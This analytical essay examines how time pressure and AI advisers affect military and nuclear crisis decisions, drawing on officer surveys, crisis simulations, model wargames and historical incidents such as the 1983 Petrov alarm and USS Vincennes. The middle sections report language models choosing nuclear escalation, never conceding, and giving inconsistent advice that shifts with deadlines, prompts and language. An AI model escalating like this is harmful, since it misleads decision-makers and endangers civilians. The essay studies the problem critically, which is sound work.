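Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which each person rates several invented products whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. The officers imagined the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. They rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

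| Feature of the system | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

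Officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the AI worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it. Rank made only a limited difference, which Lushenko takes as a sign of strong professional culture among senior officers. He adds that a separate study of senior British officers found that they weighed largely similar considerations.

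The ratings measure how officers feel about a system whose results they already know. The survey told them how many civilians would die, but a general choosing between the ferry and the inland road would have only a forecast, possibly from the same adviser she was deciding whether to trust. The officers also didn't have to accept or reject a recommendation, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

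Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the survey scenario described a technology that Army forces used for tasks such as strikes and relaying communications. Trust in such a system may differ from trust in an AI adviser on whether to fight. Lushenko expects the same attitudes at every level of war, and he suggests that those who disagree repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

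A separate experiment at the same two colleges that month did vary the level of decision. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, asked groups of officers about AI for tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a description without these details. Trust was 18.8% lower than in the comparison group for strategic AI under machine oversight, and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. Officers with more education trusted military AI less, while those who feared that other countries would get ahead trusted it more.

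Of the four combinations, the officers most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which senior leaders consider essential to beating a strong enemy. If so, an officer may use a system she distrusts when she thinks the alternative is to be too slow, just as distrusting the computer didn't protect Skitka's students.

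### Applying the results to senior leaders

These studies cover seniority and time pressure, but in different people. The cadets and Australian trainees had seconds to accept or ignore advice, but they had never commanded anything larger than a training exercise. The war-college officers, who had decades of service, rated imaginary systems without a deadline. None of the experiments tested a serving general, a minister or a minister's close adviser using AI with limited time to decide. Kahn and colleagues list mid- and late-career officers among the groups that researchers should test next.

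There are reasons to expect some of the results to carry over to senior leaders. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that the public's preferences are often a good guide to those of elites, unless there is a particular reason to expect a difference. They add that leaders haven't had decades of experience with AI that would give them different habits. The review of automation research found complacency in experts as well as novices, so a long career doesn't make a general immune to it. The Army also chooses many of its senior leaders from West Point graduates, so some of these cadets may eventually command brigades. But they will be using very different machines by then, and nobody knows whether cautious cadets will still be cautious after 25 years of promotions.

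The argument from elite preferences is weaker than it looks when applied to decisions. Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public partly on the grounds that relatively low-level personnel identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House". That supports using their participants as stand-ins for a radar operator, but not for a president.

A cadet could find out whether the AI was wrong by comparing the wing with a guide. But in the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't check the advice, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their count. Many senior decisions are more like the excluded rounds, so researchers would find it hard even to define the rate at which leaders follow wrong advice.

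Seniority could also increase or decrease reliance on AI. The more experienced pathologists relied less on their AI, and a general who has seen many confident plans fail might be similarly skeptical. But her experience is with armies and people, and if she knows only a little about AI, the nine-country results suggest she could rely on it more than someone who knows nothing about it. She also has less time for each subject than her staff do, and may assume that someone below her has checked the plan.

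Like cadets, ministers probably respond to claims about how well an adviser has been tested, since they depend on such claims even more. The percentages are much less likely to hold outside the study. The 8.3% figure depends on the pictures, the time limit and the fact that the cadets answered first, so it is not a sound estimate of how likely a head of government is to follow a wrong recommendation in a crisis.

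Senior leaders also influence how far everyone below them relies on AI. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior leaders' decisions, not the operator's own bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. A cadet who rejects wrong advice when working alone might accept it if her commander has ordered the staff to approve plans within a minute.

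## Crisis simulations with people and with AI models

Simulated crises resemble a senior leader's decisions more closely than aircraft-recognition tasks do, because nobody can look up the right response to a blockade or a missile warning. Researchers have run such simulations with people under time limits, and have posed similar choices to language models hundreds of thousands of times.

### Fifteen minutes as president

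Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation of a US president's decision during a nuclear attack. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) described trying the simulation for the *Guardian*. A siren interrupts the president in the Oval Office, and an officer takes him down to a bunker. There he hears that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, most likely aimed at America's land-based missiles, and that about two million Americans will die. A general tells him that the country will lose all of those land-based missiles unless he decides before the clock reaches zero.

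The decision window is 15 minutes, and Borger's clock showed 12 minutes 44 seconds when the general pointed it out. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast episode with Weiner, Riles says participants have seven or eight minutes to decide, which may be the time left after the briefing.

In the simulation, a military aide gave Borger three options. The smallest strike would hit missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million Russians. A full attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest would also hit war industries and the Russian leadership, killing 30 to 45 million. None of the options was to wait. Borger asked whether hackers could have caused the alarm, learned that nobody could be sure, and rejected all three. He ordered a strike to be launched only after the first missiles had landed.

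Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants up to then had picked one of the three options. Riles says two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the alarm might be false. Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and she thought some chose an option just to get the experience over with.

The participants in the formal study were Princeton students and Washington policy professionals, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. Neither the program's page nor Riles gives the number of participants, so it is hard to know how precise the two-thirds figure is. A president would know more than a student, but perhaps not about this decision, since the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill.

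In a lecture summarised by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner argued that emotion and intuition dominate these choices and that leaders may form their preferences on the spot. That would be a problem for theories of meaningful human control, in which control depends on whether a decision responds to the leader's own reasons. A leader who forms her reasons during the briefing gets some of them from whoever writes it. In the simulation, the military wrote the briefing. An AI adviser that drafted the options would supply some of those reasons instead.

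### Adding an option to the list

Weiner also tested the effect of the list of options in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch", some of whom would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that these people wanted a fourth option but lacked the presence of mind to ask for it. They may also have taken its inclusion as a sign that the advisers considered it respectable. Either way, the person who drafts the list affects how many people launch.

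Predicted losses on their own side can make people more willing to support a nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Each person chose between continuing the ground war and ending it with a nuclear strike. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half were told 2 million. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for American losses and 50% when it predicted 40,000 American deaths.

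Later in the survey, everyone saw both strikes next to the ground war. More people then chose the strike that would kill 100,000, and Scientific American reports that some of them had earlier refused to use a nuclear weapon at all. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect, and staffs rely on it when they present their favoured plan alongside bad ones.

The participants were members of the public who answered an online survey with no deadline, so a badly built list can mislead people even when they have plenty of time. Under a deadline, people lose the chance to ask who made the list and what they left off.

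### People and models in the same wargame

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same US–China crisis to national-security experts and to language models. The game had no nuclear options. Later researchers describe the result differently. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say only that the models' responses could be more aggressive and that they shifted when the scenario changed. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because aggression that depends on the scenario isn't a general tendency toward war. The models Lamparth and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

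Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested newer models, but without human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.

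| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of the games. That figure probably overstates how often a weapon went off, because some actions above that level are threats, and a game would still count if a model jumped straight to a threat. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

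Payne takes this as evidence that the taboo against using nuclear weapons hardly restrained the models. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for part of the models' behavior. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, whereas a real president who used a nuclear weapon would face consequences that the scoring left out, such as losing allies.

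The models all played under the same rules, so the rules can't explain why they differed. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini played the same crisis in 16 turns and reached the threat of a strategic strike.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Twelve of Payne's games had a fixed deadline and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. On a scale where all-out war scores 1,000, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude escalated about equally far in both kinds of game.

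The 17% seems to be one out of six appearances, counting both sides of the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in a thousand. But each deadline came with its own story, such as a regime fighting for survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects.

Payne writes in his main text that GPT-5.2 also didn't choose all-out war, but in some footnotes he writes that it did. Both times it reached all-out war, it had picked a lower action, which was changed by the game's accident rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one. Gemini chose all-out war once.

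The deadline in these games was a final turn, not a limit on how long a model could think, so the games are no evidence that hurry makes a model reckless. They do suggest that a model may recommend more force when it is told that time is running out and defeat is near. This is a problem for leaders, because those are also the moments when they have the least time to check a recommendation. A model that seemed restrained through months of unhurried exercises could change its advice in a real crisis.

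The models' forecasts also got worse near a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead at turn 11 and noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve might be weakening and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude had described its opponent's past behaviour correctly, so a general who checked the adviser's facts would have found no errors.

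### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the scenarios, eight American and Chinese models advised real states. They answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

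The share of answers recommending one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of GLM-4.7's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of answers, but it also had the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at 58%.

Those rates are much lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games. A model that chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time on each turn would do so at least once in about a quarter of 16-turn games, if the turns were independent. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in his table. His scoring rules probably explain some of the remaining difference, and the habit of answering each escalation with another, which a single question can't capture, may also contribute.

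The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and at least four matched on 67%. Suppose a model would recommend a conventional threat four times out of five and a nuclear threat the other time. A prime minister who asks once has a 20% chance of being advised to make the nuclear threat, with a fluent argument for it, and she could not tell from the answer that the model usually recommends something else.

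### How a tendency reaches the decision

A leader inherits her adviser's tendencies to the extent that she accepts its recommendations unchecked. Suppose she does that in a share *a* of decisions and makes up her own mind in the rest. If the adviser recommends a forceful option at rate *r* and she would choose one at rate *h*, she ends up choosing force at the rate

*ar + (1 − a)h*

Two competing advisers might have rates of 8% and 23%. If she accepts 20% of recommendations unchecked, replacing the milder adviser with the more forceful one raises her own rate by 3 percentage points. If she accepts 90% because she is short of time, it rises by 13.5 points. Her own judgement, *h*, is the same in both cases. The less time she has to check recommendations, the more the decision depends on whoever bought the software, perhaps a procurement official who compared prices two years earlier.

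The formula assumes that the adviser has no influence on the leader when she stops to think. The persuasion experiments make that doubtful, so the formula probably overstates her control.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect *a* to rise as the pace of war increases. They argue that officers who can't keep up will approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine, or quietly change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. A general might approve "the ferry plan" as one item when it contains forty orders. Hill and Gerras did not test this argument in a simulation, and it concerns fast battles with many autonomous weapons. They conclude that such battles will require a new approach to human control and that the military will probably let machines make some lethal decisions alone.

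Their account of how people behave under pressure is plausible, but the model simulations are evidence against handing decisions about escalation to AI. An officer who defers too much to an AI adviser could still object. If she were removed, escalation would happen as often as the AI recommended it, and one supplier's model recommends nuclear threats nearly three times as often as another's.

### Human teams with an AI adviser

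To find out how an AI adviser changes a group's decision, researchers would have to run the same crisis with some teams that have one and some that don't. US Air Force trials have compared AI with human planners at drawing up plans, but not how a leader then chooses among those plans. In 2024, Chivvis and Kavanagh ran a Taiwan blockade workshop that put experts and a hypothetical AI assistant in the same crisis. It had no comparison group, so it produced observations but no measurements.

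The assistant did not speed up the experts, because they stopped to question it. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought an assistant could widen the range of options if a team used it to challenge the favoured plan, and could help people look beyond the first option they heard. They worried that people would defer to the assistant, but did not report seeing this happen.

The workshop also raised a problem with having several AI assistants in one government, which a test of one person and one machine would not show. An assistant built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built by another agency, and the agencies with the most money are the most likely to build the best systems. In a cabinet meeting, the defence minister might then have a faster assistant than the foreign minister. The prime minister could hear twelve well-developed military options before the diplomats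 had finished drafting one of their own.

The experts also struggled to interpret China's moves once they believed that an AI might be making them. A risky manoeuvre could be deliberate or the result of a software fault. Chivvis and Kavanagh expected leaders to assume it was deliberate, and they cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the weapon used AI. An adviser with information about such faults could remind a leader that the manoeuvre might be accidental, but she would still need time to consider that possibility.

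### No real stakes, and answers that change

Weiner's participants, like those in the laboratory experiments, had little to lose. She told Borger that people take more mental shortcuts when the stakes are high. That would make the real decision worse than the simulated one, but no experiment can raise the stakes high enough to test this.

The objection is weaker for the models. A model works from a written description whether the crisis is real or invented, so a test can be informative without the model being afraid. The model may still answer differently if the description reads like an exercise. Payne's scenarios, with their invented superpowers, plainly read like one. Jensen and colleagues used real countries, which only partly fixes this, because the experts removed present-day alliances so that they could swap one state for another.

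Results also change with the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Some of this variation may be sensible, since a weak state with few conventional forces has different options from a strong one, but a change of language doesn't justify different advice.

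OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which neither study tested. Neither 95% nor 23% is a reliable figure for how often AI advisers escalate.

But results that vary this much give a leader little reassurance. If every model leaned the same way, she could learn the bias once and correct for it, as she would with a hawkish admiral. Instead, she would have to learn it again for each version, each kind of crisis and perhaps each way of asking. Some of this checking takes little time, because a fast AI adviser can answer the same question five times while a human aide answers it once. If the five answers disagree, though, someone still has to read them and work out why.

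## Past accidents and crises in which time decided the outcome

Real crises have stakes that no simulation can reproduce, and their tapes, radar logs and witnesses sometimes let investigators time events to the second. The best-documented cases predate AI advisers of the kind now in use. In most of them, officers at consoles faced the decision. National leaders or their closest aides faced it in only two, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a false nuclear alarm in 1979.

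### Cuba, October 1962

On the morning of Tuesday 16 October, President John F. Kennedy learned that photographs from a U-2 spy plane showed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He secretly recorded the meetings that followed. Near the end of the first one he said, "We're going to take out these missiles." He left open only whether to bomb other military targets as well, and whether to invade.

The case for an air strike weakened over the next five days. Further flights found more sites, including some for longer-range missiles, which a strike planned on Tuesday would have missed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a naval blockade that evening, and several advisers later compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. By Saturday Kennedy favoured the blockade. On Sunday the general who would have led the air strike told him that even a very large one would probably leave some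 missiles intact. Kennedy announced the blockade on Monday evening, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

The president's brother Robert wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and far riskier course. George Ball, then under-secretary of state, wrote decades later that a decision in the first 48 hours would almost certainly have been wrong. Both men had reason to praise a process they had taken part in, and Robert Kennedy sounds more willing to invade on the recordings than he does in his book. But the president's early preference for a strike is also on tape, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

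The extra days improved the choice, but the Americans still had some facts wrong. The Soviet force in Cuba had more than 40,000 troops, about four times the CIA's estimate, and nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that it could have used against an invasion. Kennedy's advisers still didn't know about those weapons when they chose the blockade.

Kennedy had days to deliberate in the Cuban missile crisis largely because Khrushchev didn't yet know that the Americans had found the missiles. Kennedy did face one deadline, since a strike would be safer before the missiles could be fired. That deadline passed while he and his advisers were still debating, when the CIA reported on Saturday that eight missiles could probably be fired. A staff with a fast AI adviser might have given Kennedy a finished strike plan on Tuesday afternoon, when he was most ready to approve it.

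### False nuclear alarms, 1979 to 1983

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, William Odom, a military assistant, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were flying towards the United States. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and decided to wait for confirmation before waking him. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reprints this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski.

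The missiles on the displays came from test software that NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, was using to simulate a Soviet attack. The simulation had somehow reached the live displays. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. By the time officers cancelled the alarm, ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board.

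Officers could check the alarm within minutes because they had evidence that didn't pass through the faulty computer. In the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine while ground radars track the missile itself. A real mass attack should have appeared on both.

The same arrangement worked on 3 June 1980. At 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's routine messages. Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes staff at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different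 command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's staff had no way to see the messages it was sending out. Its engineers later added a display for them, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting the bombers.

In both cases independent sensors settled the question quickly, so more time would have added little, but less time could have been disastrous. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom had argued that same autumn against a plan to launch missiles on warning of an attack, because the warning systems were "just not good enough". A policy of launching quickly would have left no time for the other sensors to show that the warnings were false.

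Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to judge whether a missile alarm was real before independent evidence could arrive. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Ground radars could not check the warning until any missiles rose above the horizon. In 1999 Petrov told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had reported the alarm as false after about five minutes. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite warning.

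Petrov had reason to distrust the warning system before the alarm. He had helped write its operating instructions and thought the Soviet authorities had rushed it into service. He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was lucky that the alarm showed so few, since by the same reasoning he would have believed the 1979 alarm, which showed 2,200. Waiting for the radars would have been a surer test because they would have found nothing. This account relies mostly on Petrov's own memory, and he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. It isn't certain that he prevented a war, since his superiors might also have waited for the radars if he had passed the warning on.

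### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators recovered the ship's data tapes, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew reported.

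| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles, just after take-off | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the admiral they would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report a descent |
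| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired |

The aircraft climbed throughout and transmitted only a civilian identification code. The report that it was an F-14 came from a separate device that reads such codes. Its operator selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept picking up signals from near the airport, probably including one from a military aircraft on the ground. A console operator then began calling out, and eventually shouting, that the airliner was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him, which showed a climb. He told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

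Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry's documents don't support the first claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgment. There is also little sign that anyone read the correct altitude and disbelieved it. The officer relied too much on his colleagues, who had relied on one genuine signal from the wrong aircraft. None of this was overtrust in Aegis, and the investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had used its data alone.

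Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history by the director of the US Navy's historical command, attributes the reported descent to a mix-up of track numbers. In his account, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about track 4474, he received correct data about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry ruled this out and thought stress had led the console operator to fit what he saw to the attack he expected. Yet the inquiry's own timeline lists track 4474 at 06:52 as an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Cox's version is hard to dismiss because crew members recalled the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, when it was really about 380.

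Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers's real decision window was less than a minute. Extra time might not have saved the airliner. Rogers had waited a minute and a half while it flew about ten miles past the point where he had said he would fire, and the information reaching him got worse during that time. His adviser could have checked the readout in a few seconds.

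Senior officers disagreed about whether the report of a descent was pivotal. Crist thought it might have been. Crowe doubted it, because a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible threat.

In the same few minutes, Commander David Carlson, whose frigate USS *Sides* was 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing, detected no military radar and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell the *Vincennes* because, according to Cox, he assumed its more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture, so the overtrust in Aegis that morning was on the *Sides*, not the *Vincennes*.

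Unlike Carlson, Rogers was also in a gunfight. The aircraft's speed left him little time to decide, and he had reduced that time himself by chasing the gunboats at full speed into Iranian waters, against standing orders. While the airliner approached, he was watching the boats, one of his two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had sent books and equipment flying around the control room.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, in Bahrain, was the officer furthest from the consoles on the *Vincennes* and had the least chance to check the information. He heard that an F-14 was closing on the ship and that Rogers intended to fire unless it turned away. He agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. His staff had no time to verify the report. Less had the authority to forbid the shot, but he had only his subordinates' description of the aircraft, which was not a fighter. A head of government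 who hears an AI adviser's conclusion second-hand would be in much the same position.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that a US investigation found the operators had fired within their rules and in what they perceived as self-defense.

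The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the operators had about one minute to decide. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which argues for a five-second minimum review, says they had less than ten seconds. The British figure is more dependable because the board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements.

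If the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But waiting looked dangerous to them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They also had few ways to use the minute. The aircraft didn't answer their electronic request to identify itself because its transponder had a fault that the pilot and navigator didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the operators reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture.

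Patriot's settings made the error more likely. The Army had programmed the system to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so its criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the whole system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than the conditions in Iraq, where the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

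With those numbers, even rare mistakes can make up a large share of engagements. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few enemy missiles, those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements.

The second loss, a US Navy F-18, happened after commanders had added a pause. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how they put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a "second look" before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He didn't know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready. The missile found no target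 where the false track had been, locked onto the F-18 and killed its pilot.

The commanders had created more time to decide, and an officer removed it without realising. Hawley blames poor training and a naive trust in automation, which he had warned the Army about in 1992. He also thought a board was unfair to recommend an official reprimand for the officer, because it judged him with hindsight. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Patriot caused no more friendly-fire losses, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas the batteries defended, so the restriction was never tested against a real attack.

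### The stock market, 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, an investment fund set a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The fund had previously taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, partly by hand.

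Fast automated traders bought the first contracts and after some minutes began to resell them. That raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold more, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. In an invented example, other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of that, or 900, in the next minute. If fast traders pass each of those 900 around ten times, they add 9,000 to the volume, so the program sells 1,710 in the following minute and 2,439 in the one after. Its sales would level off at 9,000 a minute, ten times the initial rate. If fast traders passed each contract around 12 times, the program's sales would keep rising until it had sold everything.

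The real traders did pass contracts around. In 14 seconds, shortly before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than they had started with. A program that measured volume registered this as a busy market with plenty of buyers, although prices had fallen more than 5% in less than five minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices steadied and then rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market. In five seconds, few people can have worked out what was happening, so the halt more likely helped by interrupting the loop while new buy orders came in. But this is a single event, and prices might have recovered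 at about that time without the halt. The fund may not have been the only cause of the crash either. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that US prosecutors said had contributed to it.

The halt covered only the futures. From about 2:45 a second collapse spread through individual shares, and some sold for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares, but other exchanges didn't. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* describes the regulators' early view that this difference made matters worse, because trading had spread across many exchanges and could continue elsewhere. In June the regulators approved a rule to stop trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. An advisory committee thought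 the five-second futures halt had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

An exchange can impose a pause on everyone because every trade has to go through its computers. Traders lose nothing to their rivals during the pause because the rivals have stopped too. Exchanges also cancelled some 20,000 of that afternoon's most extreme trades. In a war, nobody controls both sides' weapons, and nobody can undo a missile strike. A general who pauses for five minutes is in a similar position to the New York exchange when it slowed down alone, because the enemy can use those minutes to move its guns.

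A pause by only one side can still be worthwhile, depending on what the adversary can do in the meantime. By waiting five days, Kennedy lost the chance to strike before any missile was ready, but he gained better photographs and a safer plan. For the Patriot crew, waiting meant risking their own lives. Two hostile states could arrange a halt like the market's only if they agreed on it in advance and each could check that the other had stopped.

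### When more time helps

| Case | Time to decide | Main problem | Probable effect of more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Days | First preference was for a risky strike | Changed the choice |
| NORAD, 1979 | 3–7 minutes for the president | Test data on live displays | Little, because other sensors settled it |
| Petrov, 1983 | About 5 minutes | Satellite misread sunlight | Radar would have settled it |
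| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew misreported correct data | Uncertain |
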